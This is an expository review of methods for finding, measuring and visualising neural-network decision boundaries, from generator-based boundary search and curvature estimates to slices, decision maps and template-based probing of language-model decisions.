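### Boundary pictures that look real

The images on a straight line between two photographs in pixel space are blends that a camera would produce only by accident. Halfway from a dog to a ship, for example, every pixel is the average of a dog pixel and a ship pixel. After enough queries, HopSkipJump instead produces an image that looks just like the original, with faint noise that changes the classifier's answer. These images are real points on the boundary, but they show little about where the classifier stops calling something a dog as dogs become less typical.

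To avoid blending two photographs pixel by pixel, an investigator can use a generator, a network trained on many images of the relevant kind to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The investigator moves between latent vectors instead of changing pixels, and queries the classifier with the generated images. Bisection still works, because if the two starting images have different labels, the label must change somewhere along the continuous path between them. An image halfway between two animals may show a single animal with some features of each.

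This depends on how the generator organises its latent vectors. In many generators a single vector controls everything, so random changes to it tend to blur or distort the picture. The StyleGAN generator first converts its random input into an intermediate vector with a separate part for each layer of the network. In StyleGAN2, roughly, the first three layers control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. An investigator can therefore give a car some of a truck's shape while leaving its colour almost unchanged.

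### Mimicry

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built a search called Mimicry on this generator. It starts by drawing a latent vector for some class, say the digit 5, and generating the picture. If the classifier doesn't answer "5", Mimicry draws again. It then looks at the classifier's probabilities and takes the second most likely class as its target. If that is 6, it generates a 6 and mixes the two latent vectors:

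w′ = κ × w₅ + (1 − κ) × w₆

There is a separate weight κ for each layer, so the mixture can take its shape mostly from one digit and its texture mostly from the other. An evolutionary algorithm tries populations of weights and keeps the better ones. Its main objective is to reduce

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the original and target classes. The dog and cat probabilities of 0.696 and 0.256 from the first section would give 0.46, and an even split gives 0. A second objective rewards weights unlike those already tried. If another class turns out to be closer during the search, the target can change.

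Mimicry needs score access, because it uses the classifier's probabilities to choose the target and to measure progress. It also needs a generator trained on the same data as the classifier, and an outsider testing a commercial model would often not have that data. Weißl and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses none of the classifier's internals, but they acknowledge that a recent survey would call it "data-box".

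The five networks tested shared one architecture, WideResNet-50-2, and each was trained on a different image dataset: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) or ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments used only the first ten classes, which are fish and birds. Each search used up to 15,000 queries to produce one boundary picture, and there were ten searches per class.

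The experiments compared Mimicry with two earlier tools, Sinvad and DeepJanus. Sinvad also searches a generator's latent space, but it uses a single vector and random noise. DeepJanus represents an image as a set of strokes and moves their control points, which limits it to the first three datasets.

Weißl and colleagues measured closeness to the boundary by how far the classifier's probabilities were from an even split between two classes. Mimicry came closer than both tools on all five collections, and seven of the eight differences were statistically significant, all except the one with Sinvad on the handwritten digits. This measures closeness in the classifier's output, so it doesn't show how much the picture would have to change to cross the boundary. Sinvad's stopping rule ended its searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the smallest possible budget, which may explain part of its deficit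 there.

The searches also differed in how often the original class had dropped out of the classifier's top two answers. On ImageNet, this happened in 7% of Mimicry's pictures and 59% of Sinvad's. On house numbers, it happened in 1% of Mimicry's, 23% of Sinvad's and 28% of DeepJanus's.

About 20 people per collection then looked at ten pictures from each tool and ticked every class they could recognise. A picture counted as valid for a person who recognised any class at all:

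| Collection | Valid: Mimicry | Valid: Sinvad | Valid: DeepJanus | Original or target class seen: Mimicry | Original or target class seen: Sinvad | Original or target class seen: DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% | 88.2% | 62.8% | 78.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.4% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 69.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| SVHN | 86.5% | 67.3% | 79.0% | 56.5% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
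| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 58.9% | – | 55.9% | 37.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 71.1% | 70.7% | – | 25.2% | 30.7% | – |

The generator solves the problem of unnatural pictures for digits, but works much less well for photographs. On ImageNet, the classifier was split between two classes, but people recognised either one only about a quarter of the time. Ten pictures per tool is a small sample, and the search can only find regions that contain an image the generator can produce.

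Mimicry's better results take longer to produce. On MNIST, 15,000 rounds of search took 79 seconds with Mimicry and 3 seconds with Sinvad. On ImageNet, Mimicry took 413 seconds and Sinvad took 8.

### Bayesian-guided search

Another way to keep pictures recognisable is to start from a real one and change only the part that matters most to the classifier. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) does this with a method called BayesWarp. BayesWarp chooses the part to change with saliency maps, which use the network's gradients, so it isn't a pure input-output method, though the search that follows needs only the network's scores.

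BayesWarp keeps the most salient 10% of pixels, groups neighbouring ones into patches, draws boxes around the patches and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. The boxes may cover at most 60% of the picture. It then lays a coarse grid over the selected area and brightens or darkens each cell by some amount, with smooth transitions between cells. The grid is 4 by 4 for ImageNet, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10 and a single cell for MNIST. This keeps the search manageable because the method chooses a handful of numbers instead of one for every pixel.

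BayesWarp chooses which changes to try by fitting a Gaussian process to the queries so far. This statistical model predicts the result of an untried change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. BayesWarp draws 32 candidate changes, adds the predicted result and the uncertainty for each, and tries the one with the highest total. It therefore favours changes that look promising and changes it has little information about. When progress stalls, it adds random noise.

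The quantity it tries to raise is λp_target − (1 − λ)p_original, where λ = p_target / (p_target + p_original). Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the search from weakening the old answer to strengthening the new one. But putting the definition of λ into the formula gives

(p_target² − p_original²) / (p_target + p_original) = p_target − p_original

so the weights cancel out, leaving the plain difference between the two probabilities. It is zero where the two classes are tied, much like Mimicry's measure. BayesWarp continues after the first crossing, then moves on to the next most likely class when that class's share of the budget runs out.

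Duan and colleagues used 100 starting pictures from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, tested two networks on each collection, and allowed 10,000 changes per starting picture. The version based on the saliency method SmoothGrad changed the label of every starting picture at least once on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and of just under half on MNIST. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, they report 5,604 label changes, compared with 2,843 for ADAPT and about 4,390 for NSGen, two methods that use the activity of individual neurons to guide the search.

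They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the saliency step, the ResNet50 count fell to 2,914, and the changed pictures resembled their originals less. With random choices in place of the Gaussian process, the count fell to 280. In all six networks, the count with random choices is 5.0% of the full method's count, matching to the last printed digit. Averages from separate random runs would hardly ever agree so exactly, so although the large drop looks like strong evidence for the guided search, the comparison needs an independent check.

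Duan and colleagues call every changed label a failure, whether or not the new label is wrong. But a picture of a 4 that has gradually turned into a 9 should get a new label. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) try to separate expected label changes from unexpected ones. They draw a sphere of fixed radius around each of many pictures that people have labelled, and query random points on its surface. If the label changes at a point that also lies within the radius of a labelled picture from another class, they assume that the boundary belongs nearby and don't report the change. This rule filters out changes only where spheres overlap, so the radius must be more than half the distance between two pictures with different labels.

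Either kind of label change is useful for mapping. The original picture and the changed one have different labels, so an investigator can bisect between them to locate a point on the decision boundary as precisely as needed.

### Ranking pairs of inputs

A search can produce thousands of boundary pairs, and somebody has to decide which ones to look at. Software testers have the same problem with ordinary programs, where mistakes tend to gather at the edges between cases. Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto (2022), in *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection*, rank pairs by what they call the program derivative. For a program P and inputs a and b, it is

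distance between P(a) and P(b) / distance between a and b

A high value means that two similar inputs have very different outputs. For example, a function that turns a number of bytes into readable text returns "99.9 kB" for 99,949 and "100.0 kB" for 99,950. If we measure the distance between outputs by the difference in their length, both the outputs and the inputs are 1 apart, so the pair scores 1/1 = 1. The inputs 99,949 and 99,951 are on either side of the same boundary but are 2 apart, so they score 1/2. The inputs 99,951 and 99,952 have the same output, so they score 0.

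The ranking depends on how we compare the outputs. The change from "999.9 MB" to "1.0 GB" scores higher than the change from "9B" to "10B" when we compare lengths. Comparing characters instead reverses the order.

To find the pairs, Dobslaw and colleagues tried two methods. The simpler one compares random inputs with their immediate neighbours. The other takes larger and larger steps in one direction until the output changes, then bisects, so it can start from one input instead of two with different outputs. In ten-minute runs on a function that builds calendar dates, the simple method found an average of 4,352 pairs and the stepping method found 897. But the stepping method found more kinds of boundary. When they sorted the pairs into 11 groups of similar behaviour, the simple method covered 5 groups and the stepping method covered 7.5 on average.

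They tested the method on four ordinary programs and no neural networks. It carries over to classifiers, but the choice of output matters even more. Consider two pairs of inputs to network A. One goes from (0.45, 0.45) to (0.55, 0.55) and crosses the boundary. The other goes from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.6, 1.6) and lies well inside the "yes" region:

| Output compared | Pair across the boundary | Pair inside "yes" |
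|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Label ("yes" = 1, "no" = 0) | 7.07 | 0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.35 | 0.14 |

With scores, the program derivative is just the steepness of the network, which is the same for both pairs. Labels distinguish the pairs perfectly but can't guide a search, because the derivative is 0 until a pair straddles the boundary. Dobslaw and colleagues anticipate this difficulty and compare it to looking for a needle in a haystack. Probabilities are a compromise, since they change fastest near an even split and so give some indication that the boundary is close.

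They also introduce a bias. Network A's score is steeper across the sloping piece of its boundary than across the vertical and horizontal pieces, so tight pairs score about 0.35 on the sloping piece and at most 0.25 on the other two. An investigator who kept only the highest-ranked pairs would find the sloping piece repeatedly and might miss the others.

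## Measuring and drawing the shape of the boundary

An investigator who can find points on the boundary can also measure how far it is from a given input and how sharply it bends. Both measurements work in thousands of dimensions, but a picture shows only a two-dimensional slice of the input space, and how the boundary looks depends partly on which slice is chosen.

### Distance

The distance from an input x to the boundary is the length of the smallest change that gives the input a different label:

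D(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that label(x + Δ) ≠ label(x)

Here Δ is a list of changes, one for each input value, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two points with the same score can be at different distances from the boundary. In network A, the point (2, −3) is 1 away, because x1 has to fall from 2 to 1. The point (1, 1) has the same score but is only 0.71 away, because lowering both inputs together reduces the score faster.

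For a large network, finding the exact distance from an input to the nearest boundary is usually infeasible. The distance to any input that the network labels differently is an upper bound, and a better search may lower it. Bisection along a random direction also gives an upper bound, but a very loose one, because random directions are nearly at right angles to the boundary's normal. For a picture with 3,072 values, a random direction that reaches a flat boundary typically does so at about √3072, or 55, times the shortest distance.

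### Curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the boundary's normal turns as you move along it. A flat boundary has curvature 0, and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so small circles bend more sharply than large ones. In more dimensions the boundary can bend differently in different directions, as a cylinder bends around its axis but not along it. With n input values, each boundary point has n − 1 principal curvatures, one for each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along the surface. The mean curvature is their average.

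To compute them, let F be the logit of one class minus the logit of the other, so that the boundary is where F = 0. Let g be the gradient of F (its slope with respect to each input) and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖g‖

The numerator is the rate at which the slope of F changes in direction v. Dividing by the steepness ‖g‖ removes the effect of the logits' scale, which doesn't change the boundary. For F = x1² + x2² − r², whose boundary is a circle of radius r, the second derivative is 2 in every direction and the steepness on the boundary is 2r, so the formula gives the correct curvature, 1/r. The sign depends on which class comes first in F.

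In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) derive the curvature in full and check their method on spheres, where it is correct to within rounding. They report that a formula published by Poole and colleagues in 2016 fails the same check. However, for a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, the older formula's average errors all equal 1/(nr), the error that would result from adding one zero to n − 1 correct curvatures. The formula therefore seems to include a direction that doesn't lie on the boundary, while its other curvatures look right.

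In a ReLU network, the curvature is zero inside each cell and undefined at the bends. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured curvature in networks that used ELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU.

### How close the boundary is to ordinary pictures

The distance to the nearest boundary point doesn't show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many. From the origin, network A's nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 away. At right angles to that direction, the boundary is 1.41 away, at (1, −1). If the whole boundary were the sloping piece extended forever, a search in this second direction would run parallel to it and never reach it.

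Paiton and colleagues counted such directions for networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values each. They took 100 test pictures, 10 from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each picture, an optimiser searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on until it had 50 perpendicular directions. The optimiser traded off the length of the change against the network's loss, the measure of error used in training. It optimised this loss through the network itself, so the study isn't purely black-box. The distances it found are upper bounds.

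The main comparison was between ordinary training and adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures that an attack has deliberately altered. Paiton and colleagues report each network's accuracy after changes of various lengths. Dividing by its accuracy on unaltered pictures gives the number of the 100 pictures with a boundary within each distance:

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
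|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.1, spread evenly across the picture, alters each value by about half a step on the 0–255 brightness scale. With ordinary training, nearly half the pictures had a boundary within 0.1. For 89 of them, even the tenth direction reached a boundary within 0.25. Adversarial training raised the median distance to the nearest boundary from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1.

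Paiton and colleagues then looked between these directions. In the subspace spanned by the first m directions, they drew 100 random directions and used bisection to find the distance to the boundary along each one. This stage needs only the network's labels. The distance rose smoothly with m, with most of the growth in the first few dimensions. In the 50-dimensional subspace around one picture, the boundary was 0.093 away on average. They conclude that the inputs that fool a network fill large continuous areas near ordinary pictures, contrary to earlier suggestions that such inputs are isolated or sit on sharp spikes of the boundary.

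The evidence for this is good within the 50 directions, but these cover a small part of the 3,072-dimensional input space, and the optimiser selected them because the boundary is close along them. Many random directions also reached the boundary only after leaving the valid range of pixel values. Paiton and colleagues left these out, keeping at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The missing crossings are probably farther away than the rest, so the averages are likely to be too low. The problem was worse on handwritten digits, where 90% of the directions in a six-dimensional subspace met the ordinary network's boundary outside the valid range.

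They measured the boundary's curvature near 50 of the pictures. The boundary was more curved between a picture and its altered version than between two test pictures, and more curved in the subspaces of nearest directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. These results fit with *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), which found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in very few, and that different images share those few directions.

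Adversarial training also made the wrong labels found around a picture more varied for eight of the ten classes. In a second, larger architecture, this happened for only six, so the effect may be weak.

The second architecture, WideResNet-70-16, gave almost the same distances as the first, ResNet-50, after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away in the larger network, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between training methods. Paiton and colleagues conclude that training method affects distance and curvature more than architecture or test accuracy does. They trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, although results were similar across five training runs on handwritten digits. Both architectures are residual networks, so the comparison can't show how a very different design would behave.

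### Planar slices

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared a wider range of designs by drawing their decision regions on planar slices. Any three pictures a, b and c define a plane, which contains every point

a + s(b − a) + t(c − a)

for all numbers s and t. The investigator queries a grid of points on the plane and colours each one by its label. Somepalli and colleagues make the two axes perpendicular by removing the part of c − a that is parallel to b − a, and they extend the grid slightly beyond the three pictures. If both axes have the same scale, distances on the slice are true distances in the input space.

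Every coloured point shows the network's actual output, but the grid can miss a region narrower than its spacing. *SyReNN* (2021) avoids this problem by computing the exact boundaries on a two-dimensional region, though it requires the network's weights. One of its examples is a network whose output is a recommended turn for an aircraft when another approaches.

A slice shows only the points in its plane. A photograph can appear deep inside its region even though the boundary is 0.1 away, because the plane is very unlikely to contain the direction that leads to the boundary.

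To compare networks, Somepalli and colleagues trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each pair of networks they computed the share of points with matching labels, using 500 slices of 2,500 points each. These are the results for networks of the same design trained with SGD, a standard training algorithm:

| Architecture | Agreement between training runs | Test accuracy |
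|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| ViT (transformer) | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLPMixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Convolutional networks had similar decision regions even when their designs differed. The regions of the transformer, MLPMixer and a plain fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. Wider convolutional networks agreed more between training runs. Agreement also depended on the training algorithm, ranging from 79.8% to 87.2% for ResNet-18 across three algorithms. Training a network to imitate another network's outputs usually brought its regions closer to that network's than training it on the original labels did.

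Somepalli and colleagues claim that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The accuracies in the table contradict the first part of that claim. One network is right on 95.3% of the test pictures and the other on 75.5%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of them. Some of the difference between their slices may come from how well each network learned the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design.

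Somepalli and colleagues also used slices to study network size. They trained ResNet-18 at many widths on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong, and counted the connected regions on each slice. The count peaked near the critical width, where the network first had enough capacity to fit most of the training data, including the wrong labels. Retrained networks also agreed with each other least near this width. Wider networks also fitted the wrong labels, but with fewer regions. As a check, the researchers used bisection to measure the distance to the boundary in 10 random directions from each of 5,000 pictures. Beyond the critical width, these distances grew, even around mislabelled pictures, which suggests that fitting the wrong labels didn't require the extra regions.

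### Decision boundary maps

A slice passes through three chosen pictures, whereas a decision boundary map tries to show a whole dataset at once. *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* lists the steps, which come down to four:

- Project the dataset onto the page. An algorithm such as t-SNE gives each picture a position and tries to put similar pictures close together.
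- Fit an inverse projection, a function that turns positions on the page back into pictures. It can be a neural network trained on the positions and pictures from the first step.
- Lay a grid of pixels over the page and use the inverse projection to generate a picture for each one.
- Query the classifier with these pictures and colour each pixel by the label.

Only the last step involves the classifier, and label access is enough. A map of 300 by 300 pixels takes 90,000 queries.

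The first step loses information, because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between points in thousands of dimensions. Different pictures can land on the same spot. The second step, the inverse projection, has to fill in what was lost. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, explain that developers test an inverse projection by how well it reconstructs known pictures, but there is typically no correct answer to check it against between those pictures.

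A one-dimensional map of network A shows how the choice of inverse projection affects the map. Suppose the projection keeps x1 and discards x2. The inverse projection then has to supply a value for x2 before the map can be coloured. If it always supplies −1, the network's answer changes at x1 = 1, but if it supplies 0.5, the answer changes at x1 = 0.5. Both maps are correct for the points queried. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* reports that real maps of the same model also differ significantly between inverse projections.

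Each pixel of a map produces one picture, so the pictures form a two-dimensional sheet in the input space. *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) shows that the lines on a map are where this sheet cuts the true boundary. Even for three-dimensional data, three mapping methods covered only a surface. *LCIP* (2026) describes the same limit in all existing methods. A decision boundary map is therefore a slice too, but a curved one, and the reader can't tell from the map how it curves.

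Machado and colleagues tested whether distances on a map match distances in the full input space. They mapped a network that classifies handwritten digits, then used DeepFool, an attack that needs the network's gradients, to estimate how far each generated picture was from the nearest boundary in that space. The distance from a pixel to the nearest change of colour didn't reflect the true distance, and some entire areas of the map were close to a boundary that it didn't show. The network's confidence didn't indicate the true distance either, since it was high almost everywhere except beside the lines on the map. When they added ten mislabelled pictures from one of the areas near a hidden boundary to the 5,000 training pictures, the retrained network's map changed visibly.

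### Separate pieces and holes

On a slice, one class often appears as several separate regions, which may be joined outside the slice. For example, Network A's "yes" region is split in two on the line from (2, −2) to (−2, 2), but a path through (2, 2) connects the pieces without leaving "yes". Connections seen on a slice are more reliable than separations, because two points joined by a path within the class on the slice are also connected in the full input space, unless the grid missed a gap.

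Trained image classifiers behave much like network A here. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) drew straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship pictures in a test set. The label stayed "ship" along 89% of the lines. The other 11% of pairs could still be linked by routes through other ship pictures, so all the pictures lay in one connected region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* also found paths between pictures of the same class along which the label stayed the same.

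A region in one piece can still have a hole, as a ring does, and a loop around the hole can't be filled in without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for such holes in six ImageNet classifiers. They joined four pictures with the same label into a loop that kept the label throughout, then tried to fill it with a surface that did too. They started with a simple blend of the four pictures. Where a patch of the surface contained a wrong label, the procedure divided it into four and used the network's gradients to push any wrongly labelled new corners back into the region. It accepted a patch if every point in a test grid had the right label, or if the patch's corners did and were within half a grey level of each other.

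The procedure filled all 6,000 loops. The initial blend needed no repair in 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the network. In the other cases, a drawing of the blend would have shown patches of other classes inside the loop, but the procedure went around them. Gaps in a two-dimensional picture are therefore weak evidence of gaps in the region.

Swaminathan and Akgün also tested the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. The procedure correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a level or less. When they rechecked two of the finished ImageNet surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong label. So the result holds at the tested resolution but doesn't prove that the regions have no holes.

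The procedure doesn't always work on every network, either. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. Swaminathan and Akgün first had to adjust the untrained networks' scores because those networks gave almost every picture the same label, so the gap may not be due to training alone.

All these tests start from pictures in a dataset, so they would miss any piece of a region that contains none of those pictures. For example, an island that the network labels "dog" between three photographs of other things could still be separate from the rest of the "dog" region. The surfaces can also pass through inputs with invalid pixel values.

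### Apparent size

The area of a region on a slice is a poor guide to how much of the input space the region fills. For example, the largest ball that fits in a ten-dimensional cube fills 0.25% of the cube, but it covers 79% of a square slice through the centre parallel to two of the edges.

Slices through photographs are also unrepresentative of the input space. When Somepalli and colleagues drew slices through pictures of random pixels, the colourful patterns disappeared and each network gave nearly everything one or two labels; DenseNet labelled all of it "bird". This is to be expected, because smooth functions are nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional cube, but nobody could have predicted the size of DenseNet's "bird" region from slices through photographs.

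The area of a class on a decision boundary map also depends on how much room the projection gives each group of pictures, so two maps of the same classifier can show the same class at very different sizes.

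## Mapping the decisions of language models

The methods described so far depend on changing an input by a small, measurable amount. An investigator can do this to a picture by making it slightly darker, but a prompt (the text given to a language model) is a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. There is no sentence halfway between "The applicant has a job" and "The applicant has no job", so an investigator can't bisect between them.

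### What changes with text

There is no natural measure of the distance between two prompts. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the same meaning. An investigator can count the changed words or use another model to compare meanings, but these measures may give different rankings of which prompts are closest. An investigator can avoid this problem by writing a template with blanks and varying only the numbers that fill them, because numbers do have distances and midpoints.

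The output is also text, and many different replies can express the same decision. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts whose two most probable outputs are equally probable, and it counts every distinct text as a separate output. A prompt for which "Yes" and "Yes." tie as the most probable outputs is therefore on a boundary, just like one for which "Yes" and "No" tie. One version of Qwen-3 has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and handles texts of up to 32,768 tokens, so the number of possible decision regions has about 170,000 digits.

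Most investigators care about a model's decisions rather than its exact wording, so they assign each reply to a category, which is called coding. They can ask the model for a one-word answer, or have a person or another model sort its free-form replies. The coding rule affects the map. For example, counting "It depends" as a refusal enlarges the refusal region even though the model hasn't changed.

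Exact ties are also rare among real prompts, because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. So investigators look for two similar prompts that lead to different decisions, or for the point on a numeric scale where the more probable answer changes.

### Estimating a choice probability

Because a chatbot usually draws its answer at random, one reply says little about how often the model would make that choice. The investigator can send the same prompt n times, each time in a new conversation, and use the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the true probability p. The typical size of the error is the standard error:

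√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a probability of one half and 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so about 95% of estimates will be between 0.40 and 0.60. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

Someone with score access can read the probability of a one-token answer from a single query. One query isn't enough if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer then depends on which reasoning it happens to generate.

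Estimating the probabilities of whole texts is much harder. Liang and colleagues sample K outputs for each prompt and compute the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the top two, which is zero on the boundary. They prove that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In their experiments, estimates from 10,000 samples were within 64 of a reference value from 20,000 samples with 90% probability. Because the measure is a square, an error of 64 corresponds to a log-probability difference of 8, which could make a prompt exactly on the boundary seem to have one output about 3,000 times as probable as the next, though Liang and colleagues don't consider such errors large.

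The standard error covers only the randomness of replies to one exact prompt. If other wordings of the same question have different probabilities, more samples of a single wording won't reveal it. Suppose the average probability over all reasonable wordings is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between wordings. An investigator who wants that average can spend 100 queries in several ways:

| Wordings, chosen at random | Samples of each | Standard error of the average |
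|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |

Sampling many wordings once each gives the best estimate of the average answer, but then the investigator can't tell whether the answers vary because of the wording or by chance. Sampling each of ten wordings ten times would give some information about both. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most probable token every time, removes most of the randomness in the replies but none of the effect of wording.

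### Pairs, series and factorial designs

The simplest experiment uses paired prompts, which differ in one respect, such as an applicant's name. The investigator runs each prompt many times and compares how often the answer is "yes". With 100 samples per prompt and probabilities near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. A pair can also miss an effect. If an applicant's record is so good that the model always outputs "yes", changing the name will make no visible difference.

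In a graded series, the investigator varies one quantity in steps and finds where the answer switches. Here is an invented example. The prompt says that a customer wants to return an unworn jacket some number of days after buying it, and asks for one word, "accept" or "refuse". There are two wordings of the question and two orders for the options, which makes four versions. The investigator tries six delays and samples each version 100 times at each delay, a total of 2,400 queries. These are the invented numbers of "accept" answers out of 100:

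| Days since purchase | Wording 1, "accept" first | Wording 2, "accept" first | Wording 1, "refuse" first | Wording 2, "refuse" first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 20 | 98 | 97 | 92 | 88 | 94 |
| 30 | 88 | 83 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | 17 | 12 | 30 |
| 50 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The investigator then fits an S-shaped curve to each column:

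P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/s))

Here d is the delay, d₀ is the delay at which the two answers are equally likely, and s describes how gradual the switch is. All four columns have an s of about 5 days, but d₀ is 40, 38, 32 and 30 days. Averaged over the wordings, d₀ is 39 days when "accept" is the first option and 31 days when it is the second, so the order of the options moves d₀ by 8 days, while the wording moves it by only 2 days.

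The standard error of each d₀ is about 0.7 days, so chance doesn't explain the effect of order. An investigator who had used only the first column would have reported a switch at 40 days with too much confidence. The averaged column gives 35 days, which is a fair summary of the four versions, but averaging makes the model look slightly less decisive than it is, because the averaged curve is more gradual (s is about 5.5) than the curve for any single version.

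A curve can also look smooth even though the model's decisions change abruptly between two tested values. Many shops accept returns for 30 days, so a model might treat day 30 and day 31 very differently, and prompts spaced ten days apart wouldn't show how abrupt the change is. Since the delay is a number, the investigator can add prompts between 30 and 40 days, as in bisection.

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and estimates a weight for each. Suppose the prompts also state whether the customer has a receipt. With six delays, this makes 12 combinations, and the investigator can fit

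log-odds of "accept" = b₀ + b₁ × days + b₂ × receipt

where receipt is 1 or 0. In the invented example, b₁ is −1/5, or −0.2 per day. If b₂ came out at 2, a receipt would be worth 10 days of delay, which is the kind of trade-off that separate series for delay and receipt wouldn't measure.

In this formula, delay and receipt interact in their effect on the probability but not on the log-odds, much as network A's inputs interact in their effect on its label but not on its score. If the decision switches at day 35 without a receipt, a receipt raises the probability of "accept" from 27% to 73% at day 40, but by less than one percentage point at day 10. The formula would need an extra term to include an interaction in the log-odds.

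In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) queried complete grids of this kind. In one task, the model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. The other tasks, about house prices and heart disease, had four features each. Each grid had between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations, and the researchers tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, on all of them. This gave them the whole map for each task, but only for one template and a few features.

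Mayne and colleagues used the maps to check whether a model can describe its own boundary, which would save many queries. They asked each model to change an input just enough to reverse its own prediction, then compared its answer with the map. On average, only 14.9% of the answers were the smallest change that worked, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. When the researchers didn't ask for a small change, the models usually reversed the prediction but changed the input more than necessary. In 46% of the house-price cases where o3 had to raise its prediction, it proposed the largest house in the grid.

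They also tested the effect of wording by having o3 rewrite the income question 50 times. Llama 3.3 70B's answers stayed the same across the rewrites, except in a narrow band near the boundary. This is encouraging, but the test covered one model and a task with two features, and the answers varied where an investigator measuring a switch point needs them to be stable.

### Classifiers learned from examples in the prompt

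A language model can also learn a new classification task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If each example is a pair of numbers with a label, the investigator can add a new pair, ask the model for its label, and repeat this for every point on a grid. The labels form a two-dimensional map like the ones for image classifiers. The map describes the model together with the examples, because different examples give a different classifier.

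In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew such maps for models ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The prompt listed pairs of numbers such as "64 24" with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", and each map used a grid of 50 by 50 points, or 2,500 queries. Even when a straight line separated the two classes in the examples, the models' regions were ragged, with patches of one label inside the other. Giving Llama2-7B more examples didn't make the map smooth, although accuracy tended to rise.

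The maps also changed with details that shouldn't matter. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed Llama3-8B's regions, and swapping the names of the labels changed some predictions. Storing Llama2-7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed its answers mainly where the two labels were about equally likely. Zhao and colleagues made the regions smoother by training a model on many other classification tasks, or by adding examples where its predictions were least certain.

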